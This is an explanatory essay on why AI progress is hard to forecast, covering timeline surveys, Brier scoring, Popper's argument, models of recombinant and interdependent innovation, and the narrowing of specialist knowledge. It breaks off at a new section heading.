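# Why AI progress is hard to predict: the volume of research, its interdependence and the limits of specialist knowledge

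## What is being predicted, and the three claimed limits

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Governments and companies use these estimates to plan, and AI safety researchers use them to decide which problems are most urgent. The best-known kind of forecast is the AI timeline, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities by year. Timelines have changed a great deal. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's middle estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely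 drafted and staff checked. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong by about 18 years or more.

Forecasting a field requires knowing where its research stands and how its parts will combine. Three obstacles may make this difficult in AI: more research appears than anyone can read, results in one branch change what is possible in others, and few people understand more than one or two branches. It is an open question how much of the difficulty these obstacles explain, because forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to reading or expertise.

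### Benchmarks, milestones and probabilities by year

The narrowest forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The forecaster names a score and a date. One benchmark, MMLU, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, which left little room for improvement on a test that was meant to stay hard for years.

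A milestone is a described level of ability, such as human-level AI, and no single test can establish whether AI has reached it. Forecasters can give one date for a milestone, but a probability distribution is a fuller answer because it covers many years and includes the chance that the milestone is never reached.

All of these appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a survey of domain experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May of that year. The domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, not for forecasting skill, and included AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The institute gives each group's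 median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked, which a few extreme guesses barely affect.

For the benchmark question, respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

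The milestone question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. On the assumption that this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which are approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. The 2050 figure therefore does not mean that experts think AGI is more likely than not by that year.

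### What a forecaster needs to know

AI research has many subfields, each with its own methods, literature and specialists. They include language processing, computer vision, robotics, reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and, on the hardware side, chip design. Progress depends on four main inputs: computing power, data, algorithms, and the engineering that makes thousands of chips work on one training run. These inputs partly substitute for one another, since a better algorithm gets the same performance from less computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic progress at the upper end of current estimates would let developers match a given ability with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030, but the data behind those estimates are thin. In their research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020)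 suggested that AI is harder to model than other technologies because several subfields could each transform the economy on their own.

A benchmark forecast needs the current score, its recent rate of change and some idea of whether the methods behind it can still improve. A milestone forecast has to relate today's measurements to an ability that nobody has yet seen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had first based the forecast on METR's task lengths, but conceded that nobody knows what task length corresponds to the milestone. They preferred to use instead how much AI already speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

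A single estimate about one company can change such forecasts substantially. Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mostly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Before that, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029.

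A forecaster can also estimate progress without extrapolating from current systems. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) distinguishes two methods. Erdil thinks extrapolating from past abilities is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do a little, while reasoning about how hard a task is in principle suits tasks AI cannot yet do. Erdil uses the second method. The human brain proves that some compact learning algorithm can reach human-level ability. Developers already have enough computing power to match the brain's, and enough data for most tasks, but they lack the algorithm. Suppose that finding it takes between 10³⁰ operations, a high guess at what AI developers have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in between is equally likely and cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search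 covers 3 of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, and treats the result as a minimum because extra computing power can make up for a worse algorithm. The calculation requires no survey of AI's subfields, but it depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

### How forecasts earn a score

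Nobody can score a forecast until its question has resolved, meaning that the outcome is known. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% and another 60% to an AI system passing some test by December, and the system passes. The 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 60% forecast (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the system failed, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. (Some authors add the same term for the "no" outcome, which doubles all these numbers.)

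Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Reporting p = q removes the first term, but the second comes from chance and remains however much the forecaster knows. A single bad score therefore shows little about what a forecaster knew, and it takes many resolved questions to tell ignorance from bad luck.

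Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question asked what share of the contestants in a major programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. The ranges people gave for it were so narrow that at most half could turn out right, whatever the result. Not knowing the research doesn't excuse this, because a person who knows little can still be well calibrated by giving wide ranges, and anyone could have answered "between 0 and 100%" here.

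### The three limits as testable claims

The volume limit is the claim that more research appears than any forecaster can read. If this seriously harms forecasts, forecasters should miss results that were already public when they made their forecasts, and they should do better when they have more time, share out the reading or use software that reads for them. Their errors should also grow as the literature grows. It would count against the claim if forecasters who read little scored as well as those who read a lot, or if a few papers contained most of the important results. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) quotes a review of past futurists by the writer Dan Luu, who found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and filtered a huge amount of information well. That supports a milder version of the limit, in which choosing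 what to read matters more than reading it all.

The interdependence claim is that results in one part of the field affect the others, so no part can be forecast alone, and reading more in one's own area would not solve this. If the claim is right, one unforeseen result should upset forecasts in several subfields at once and in the same direction, and errors should grow with the number of separate advances that a target depends on. Erdil reproduces a table from 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. These omissions look like a cluster of related errors, though a single advance in language modelling might explain several of them without any influence between subfields. Steady overall trends would count against the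 claim, at least in practice, because if surprises in the parts cancel out, a forecaster can extrapolate the overall trend without predicting each part.

The specialisation limit is the claim that few people know enough subfields to judge the whole field. If it is right, specialists should beat outsiders on questions in their own subfield but not on others, and pooling specialists from several subfields should help more than pooling the same number from one. If specialists do no better than outsiders even in their own subfield, the difficulty has some other cause. Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence for this limit than it looks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes only about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's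 own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which differences in specialism can hardly explain.

On their own, the limits could make a forecast either too late or too early. A forecaster who misses a breakthrough will predict too late a date, and one who misses an obstacle will predict too early a date. Forecasters who are aware of the gaps in their knowledge should therefore give wide ranges, and those who are unaware of them will be overconfident.

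### Rival explanations

Vague targets may harm forecasts as much as missing knowledge does. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing operations per dollar is ambiguous, because the count depends on the numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. In one survey, two similar-sounding descriptions of AI that can do all human work drew median dates 69 years apart. Chess, by contrast, offered a precise target and a measure that everybody accepted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human players in 1997. If vagueness is the main problem,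 more precise questions should reduce errors even when forecasters know no more than before.

Another possible explanation is the lack of feedback. Nobody has scored a forecast of AGI's arrival, since it has not happened. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked forecasting specialists to rate questions for a research agenda, the specialists rated how to validate forecasts as the most important, at 4.62 out of 5. Sempere illustrates how slowly forecasters learn from experience with the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. In Brier scores, where lower is better, a forecaster who always answered 0% has a perfect total of 0 after 49 years without a catastrophe, while one who always gave the correct 2% has a total of 0.02. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, it adds 1.00 to the first forecaster's total and 0.96 to the second's, so after half a century the better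 forecaster is ahead by only 0.02. If this explanation is right, the same people should do well on AI questions that resolve within months and badly on those that take a decade.

A forecaster who understands every paper can still be wrong because of unforeseen investment. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model, "Biological Anchors", put the median arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that computing power and algorithmic efficiency then grew faster than the model assumed, and that later analyses with updated trends give central estimates around 2030. How much companies spend on computing depends on boards and investors, whose plans are not in the research literature and who may respond to forecasts. A fairly clean test of this explanation would be to put the actual spending into the old model and see how much of the error disappears.

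Unpublished work poses nearly the opposite problem to the volume limit, because too little is public. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public estimate of training compute, the computing power used to build a system, for 19 of 27 closed systems. If secrecy makes forecasting harder, company insiders should forecast better than equally skilled outsiders.

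Sempere raises two further possibilities that are harder to separate from the three limits. The first is that nobody has considered the right hypothesis, as Sempere thinks was the case before large language models arrived. Interdependence between subfields could cause this. The second is that forecasters put in too little effort. Most people on forecasting platforms are hobbyists, and the rules have often rewarded answering many questions over studying one. Such forecasters will miss published results, just as they would if there were too much research to read, but paying them for their time may be enough to fix this.

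## Theory: how uncertainty grows when results depend on one another

The interdependence limit concerns forecasting one part of a field without considering the others. A broader claim in philosophy is that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge at all, and if that is right, no amount of reading will help. In mathematical models of invention, dependence between results can slow progress, make it erratic or widen the range of possible dates, which are separate effects. Some kinds of dependence make forecasting easier.

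### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marxism and other theories based on supposed laws of history, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book's preface, sets out his two premises, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. Popper defended the second premise by saying that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. For example, a forecaster who described a new learning algorithm fully enough for others to run it would already have invented it. Popper also claimed to have a strict proof, published in 1982, that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

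Popper argued against predicting any development that the growth of knowledge may influence, which clearly includes AI timelines. He exempted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key step in Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not yet know, then of course nobody knows it, but this doesn't establish how much of it there will be. The article also mentions a weaker reply that is more useful for forecasting. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television in general terms without knowing how to build a set. Similarly, Russell and Norvig's chess forecast extended a trend in past ratings and required no knowledge of the programs that would continue it. Popper's argument rules out stating the content of a discovery in advance, but a forecaster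 can still estimate how fast a measured ability will improve, or the probability that somebody will find a working method by a given year.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that long-range unconditional predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, such as the solar system, where astronomers can predict eclipses. Unlike a law of nature, a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper accepted that trends can still be useful in practice. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate from a trend, but they have no guarantee that it will continue, and they need historical data to estimate how often trends break.

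### New ideas as combinations of old ones

Popper's argument treats a discovery as wholly new, but many economists treat it as a new combination of old things, which makes the future look easier to predict. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) uses plant breeding as a model for research, since breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. If any two ideas can form a pair, n ideas give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In an example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of them are viable, researchers gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas give 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and at the same rate these yield about 61 more ideas.

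The same formula applies to following a research field. Twenty subfields form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Someone who read the literature of all twenty would still have to do most of the work of judging which combinations matter.

The value of a single result also changes as others arrive. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* considers products that need all of their components, and derives how a component's average usefulness grows with the number of components available. When that number doubles from a large base, a component becomes on average about twice as useful for two-part products and about 16 times as useful for five-part ones. A result that looks minor today may therefore become important without anyone improving it, and a forecaster who kept only the results that already looked important would have discarded it.

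How fast knowledge grows depends on more than recombination. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to turn them into usable form. If researchers can test only 1,000 pairs of ideas a year and 1% succeed, they gain ten new ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. *Recipes and Economic Growth* shows another way an explosion of combinations can produce ordinary exponential growth. If very good ideas are rare enough, the best idea improves only with the logarithm of the number of ideas. Since n ingredients can form 2ⁿ combinations, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to n, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients.

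*Biocosmology* (2022) starts from similar premises but predicts far more dramatic growth. Its equation adds up combinations of every size, giving less weight to larger ones, and the total grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. The paper shares Popper's view that nobody can state in advance what the next step will be, yet it makes a definite forecast of the total. All three models assume that ideas combine, but they predict different rates of growth. They differ mostly in how hard it is to test combinations and how much the best ones are worth, both of which a forecaster has to learn from data.

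Some of the content of future inventions may be foreseeable too. If invention is recombination, predicting it means guessing which existing elements will be combined next. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) examines the first time two technology codes appear together on a patent, and finds signs of the combination in earlier patent language. This helps only with inventions built from elements that already have names. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) also describes the benefits of recombination as highly conditional.

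Patents also give evidence that fields influence one another. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2021. A burst of innovation in neighbouring sectors affected a sector's own innovation fairly quickly. Stronger links in the network of innovators took longer to have an effect, but the effect lasted longer. In the long run, the two mattered about equally. A forecast that ignores neighbouring sectors therefore omits a real influence, though the slower effect gives an attentive forecaster some warning.

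### When changing one part disturbs the others

Combining ideas is one form of dependence. Another occurs between the parts of a single technology. A better battery, for example, may need a different casing, which changes the weight. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of dependence. In the model, a technology has many components, each with a cost, and changing one component alters the costs of d components, including the one changed. An inventor repeatedly picks a component at random, draws random new costs for those d components, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

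Improvement becomes harder as costs fall, and much harder when parts are connected. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component has already reached 0.1. A component that affects only itself improves in one attempt out of ten. For a cluster of three, the new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. Over many attempts the model gives

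cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1 and d = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. With d = 3 it takes eight times as many, so each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in industrial records. The total number of components has no effect on this long-run rate.

Dependence slows progress here, but progress still follows a regular curve that a forecaster could extend. Progress becomes harder to predict when some components have many more connections than others. The components that are hardest to improve then make up most of the remaining cost, and predictability depends more on the number of these bottlenecks than on the number of connections. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four tied as the slowest to improve, their separate jumps partly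 averaged out and the total cost fell fairly steadily. When only one was the slowest, costs barely moved for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested the prediction about speed on 27 areas of technology, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. It counted six words in patents that tend to signal side effects or conflicts between parts. Areas with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The measure is crude, since a word like "problem" often describes something else, and the study tested how fast technologies improved, not how erratically. The model behind the prediction also assumes blind trial and error, whereas most AI researchers try to design improvements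 intelligently. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than the model predicts.

### Five uncertain inputs

A simple calculation shows how much dependence can widen a forecast's range. Suppose AI progress is the product of five inputs: the number of chips, chip speed, algorithms, data and engineering. For each input, the forecaster is 90% sure the true value is between half and twice the estimate. If every estimate were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the forecast would be off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

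If the errors are independent, they rarely all point the same way. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The 90% range for the product is therefore √5, or about 2.24, doublings either way, which is a factor of about 4.7. (This assumes that the errors in the logarithms follow a normal distribution.)

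If the errors are partly dependent, the range falls in between. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the range is √(5 + 20ρ) doublings either way. If progress doubles every year, an error of one doubling shifts the date of reaching a given level by one year.

| Correlation between errors | Product known within a factor of | Error in the date, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 2.2 years |
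| 0.2 | 8 | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 32 | 5 years |

The correlation between errors matters as much as the quality of the separate estimates, and forecasters seldom state it. In AI it is probably positive, because an investment boom pays for chips, data and engineers at once, and AI that speeds up research could improve every input. Errors can also offset each other, as when developers respond to a chip shortage by finding more efficient algorithms. In that case the range may be narrower than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests.

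Correlation between inputs makes the date harder to forecast, but it also makes a specialist's knowledge of any one input more useful. Suppose somebody learns the exact value of one input. If the errors are independent, the error in the date falls only from 2.2 years to 2. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3.9 years to about 2.4, because a surprise in the known input is also evidence about the other four. If all five errors are perfectly correlated, knowing one input removes the uncertainty altogether.

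### Milestones that need every advance or any one

A milestone may depend on whether particular advances happen at all, unlike a product of inputs, which changes gradually. Suppose five independent advances each have a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If the milestone needs all five, its chance of being reached by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of every advance and still give the milestone very different odds, because one thinks the advances are all required and the other thinks they are alternatives.

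Which facts are worth finding also depends on how the advances combine. If a milestone requires all of them, it arrives when the last one does, so a forecaster should look for the slowest. A specialist who shows that one required advance has only a 10% chance of success has shown that the milestone has at most a 10% chance, even without knowing the other four subfields. If any one advance is enough, the milestone arrives with the first success, and the specialist's finding shows only that one route is unlikely to work.

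When advances depend on one another, the chance that all of them succeed and the chance that at least one succeeds move closer together. Suppose that research goes either well or badly, with equal chances, and that each of five advances has an 80% chance of success in the good case and 20% in the bad one. Each advance still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance of getting all five is about 16%, compared with 3% if they were independent, and the chance of getting at least one is about 84%, compared with 97%. If the five always succeed or fail together, both chances are 50%. A forecaster who treats linked advances as independent will therefore be too pessimistic about milestones that need every advance and too optimistic about milestones that need only one.

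Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made a forecast of the first kind. They listed ten steps towards AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including inventing the algorithms (60%), making the AI cheap enough to run (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4%. Their geometric mean was about 58%. Raising that mean to 80% would lift the result to about 11%, so moderate disagreements about each step become a large disagreement about the total.

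The usual objection to such calculations is that a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which draws on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example from the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by multiplying the chances of passing six stages, each at most 50%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Success in the early stages was evidence that the original picture of the race was wrong, so the later probabilities should have risen. People find it hard to make that adjustment in advance, while the early successes are still hypothetical. They also tend to choose middling probabilities and forget other ways of reaching the goal.

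Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They said that each of their probabilities assumed success in the earlier steps, and that the steps were generic enough to cover different technical routes. They lowered some probabilities because they thought that progress towards such AI would make war and restrictive regulation more likely. Their defence is reasonable but incomplete, because whether a step is necessary also depends on the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical work, which does not require cheap robots, and removing the robot step alone would raise the 0.4% estimate to about 0.7%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake: a long list of alternative routes, each with a slightly inflated probability, can make almost anything look likely.

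### When the parts average out

There is a strong argument that forecasters often don't need to know how the parts of a field fit together, although the calculations so far suggest that they do. An insurer can estimate quite well how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because chance variations across many separate houses mostly cancel out. Technical progress may be predictable in the same way if it is the sum of many small advances.

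Suppose 100 lines of research each add one unit of progress a year on average, with a standard deviation of two units. Nobody can usefully predict any single line, since its typical error is twice its expected contribution. If the lines are independent, however, the expected total is 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, or 20%. With 10,000 lines, it is 10,000 units with a standard deviation of 200, or 2%. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of lines, but the error grows only with the square root of that number, so a larger field is easier to forecast as a whole even though it is harder to keep up with. Competition may make the total more predictable still, because researchers and money move from approaches that stall to those that work.

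On this view, the forecaster can ignore most of the literature. An unexpected result in one subfield matters to people working there, but it barely changes the total, and a disappointment elsewhere will probably offset it. Popper's barrier also matters much less, because the forecaster doesn't have to foresee any particular discovery.

The argument holds only if the errors are nearly independent. If the errors in every pair of the 100 lines have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 20 to 66. Adding more lines hardly helps, because the standard deviation never falls below about 63% of the expected total. The argument also fails if a few lines contribute most of the progress, or if a bottleneck limits the total, as in the uneven designs of McNerney and colleagues.

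Individual capabilities can improve irregularly. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records for electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, they looked for jumps, meaning years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. About 78% of these jumps lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a jump, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, partly because the periods were chosen to begin with a jump. M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast jumps for 204 capabilities. Adding the data they had on the range of products, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market did not improve on forecasts that used only the past record of the best products.

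The best evidence for regular totals comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock whose effect persists. Starting from past dates, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and extended that trend up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

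In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from new shocks accumulating and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the typical error is about five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at 20 years. The real errors grew in nearly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version implied, because consecutive yearly changes tended to resemble each other. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, one formula described the errors of very different technologies, even though they used no information about the events behind each cost curve. Trends did sometimes break, as Popper worried they would, but the measured errors include those breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the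 forecasts.

For solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, the method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. This forecast is modest, but it has a tested margin of error, which expert opinion usually lacks. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For the fastest, a typical yearly shock equalled roughly three quarters of a year's progress, so rapid improvement did not make it possible to predict dates precisely.

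These results support the averaging argument but don't prove it, because Farmer and Lafond found that costs changed regularly but did not test why. Their choice of technologies also made the method look more accurate. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Cost per unit is also a single continuous number, so it resembles measured trends in AI ability much more than it resembles a milestone such as AGI.

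Averaging several trend methods also doesn't remove the errors they share. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have cancelled very little of the error.

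## Theory: what specialists can and cannot judge

Forecasters can extend a cost curve without knowing why costs fall, but a milestone like AGI has no such curve, so they often ask specialists. The specialists' answers depend on how much of the field they understand and how much practice they have had at predicting dates.

### Why specialists become narrower

Researchers have to absorb existing knowledge before they can add to it, and each generation leaves more to absorb. Economists call this growing requirement the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) describes how researchers can cope by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a smaller part of the field and working in teams. One of Jones's examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew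 how to turn the design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones's model pictures the knowledge behind each area of technology, such as aircraft or drugs, as a circle. An innovator chooses a place on the circle and how much of it to cover:

amount learned = breadth × depth

Breadth is the share of the circle that the innovator covers, and depth is the total amount of knowledge in the area. Broader knowledge brings more ideas but takes more training to acquire, and depth grows as technology advances. Suppose innovators once covered a quarter of an area each, so four could cover all of it. If depth doubles and they learn no more than before, each covers an eighth and a full team needs eight people. If they learn 50% more, each covers three sixteenths and a full team still needs six. In the model, a growing population makes inventions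 more valuable, so it becomes worthwhile for innovators to train for longer over time, but their expertise still narrows.

To test this, Jones used US patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors also became less likely to change fields between patents, by about 6% per decade. Patents with a larger tree of earlier patents behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors.

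Surprisingly, in 31 of 36 technical fields, people made their first invention at about 29 on average, whether they worked on furniture or nuclear technology. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field required much longer training for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and less competition would raise incomes there. Once expected incomes are equal across fields, people are willing to train for about the same time in any of them. When a field has more to learn, people therefore specialize more narrowly instead of training longer.

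The evidence for AI is much thinner. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) examined 5,186 papers published up to 2023 in 12 long-running journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of authors and references rose over time, and faster among the preprints. Aaron Scher suggested in reply that research culture could explain this, since universities now expect students to publish more papers and collaboration is one way to do so. Harrison conceded that the original conclusion was too strong and called the data a weak addition to the evidence from other fields. The study did not measure how often AI researchers change subfields, which would be a more direct test of specialisation.

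Knowledge can also become unnecessary. *Against the burden of knowledge* gives an example from astronomy. Once astronomers replaced circular orbits with ellipses, they no longer needed the elaborate corrections of the Ptolemaic system. Something similar may have happened in AI when neural networks replaced many hand-built methods for language and vision. If general methods keep replacing specialised ones, AI researchers may need to learn less than Jones's model implies.

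### Relying on knowledge one cannot check

Outside their own specialties, researchers have to take most things on trust. Hardwig (1985), a philosopher, argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe a claim because an expert has good reasons for it. The believer has not done the research, may be unable to do it, and may not even understand the expert's reasons. But people who insisted on judging everything for themselves, Hardwig argues, would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A non-expert can ask other experts whether the first one is competent, but then depends on them too.

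A chip designer has to take claims about learning algorithms on trust, as an algorithm researcher does with claims about chips. Each can have a reasonable view about AI timelines that depends largely on the other's knowledge, but this becomes a problem when their opinions are counted. As Hardwig points out, the case for a claim is no stronger after a second person accepts it on the first person's word. If 50 researchers expect AGI in the 2030s, and 45 of them took that view from the other five, a survey will record 50 opinions based on only five people's evidence.

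Hardwig denies that B has any evidence for the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues instead that a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence. That may be right, but B's trust adds nothing to what A found out, so counting both A and B still counts A's findings twice.

### Published findings that nobody connects

Trusting experts doesn't help when the necessary knowledge is spread over several specialties and no expert has put it together. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains how this happens. When a specialty's literature grows too large, the specialty splits to keep each researcher's reading manageable. As the number of specialties grows, the number of possible connections between them grows much faster. One literature may show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. Unless someone reads both, the possible link between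 A and C goes unnoticed, even though the evidence is public.

The information scientist Don Swanson found such a case in medicine. Raynaud's disease restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, usually in the cold. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. For example, fish oil can make blood less viscous, and some patients had abnormally viscous blood. Together the two groups of articles implied that fish oil might help, but no citations connected them, and nobody seems to have proposed the idea in print before Swanson did in 1986.

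Doctors then tested it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. According to a letter by Swanson, the researchers concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay blood-vessel spasms.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples. One was a possible link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, for which more than 12 research groups later reported supporting evidence. Seven chosen cases don't show how many equally plausible connections would turn out to be false, and Swanson and Smalheiser present their method as a source of hypotheses, not proof. But the cases do show that a forecaster who asks specialists what they know can miss an implication of their combined work. In 1985, a forecaster could have interviewed every expert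 on fish oil and every expert on Raynaud's disease without hearing that fish oil might treat the disease.

Software may reduce this problem. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reproduced the fish oil discovery with statistical searches of a medical database, though they already knew what they were looking for.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

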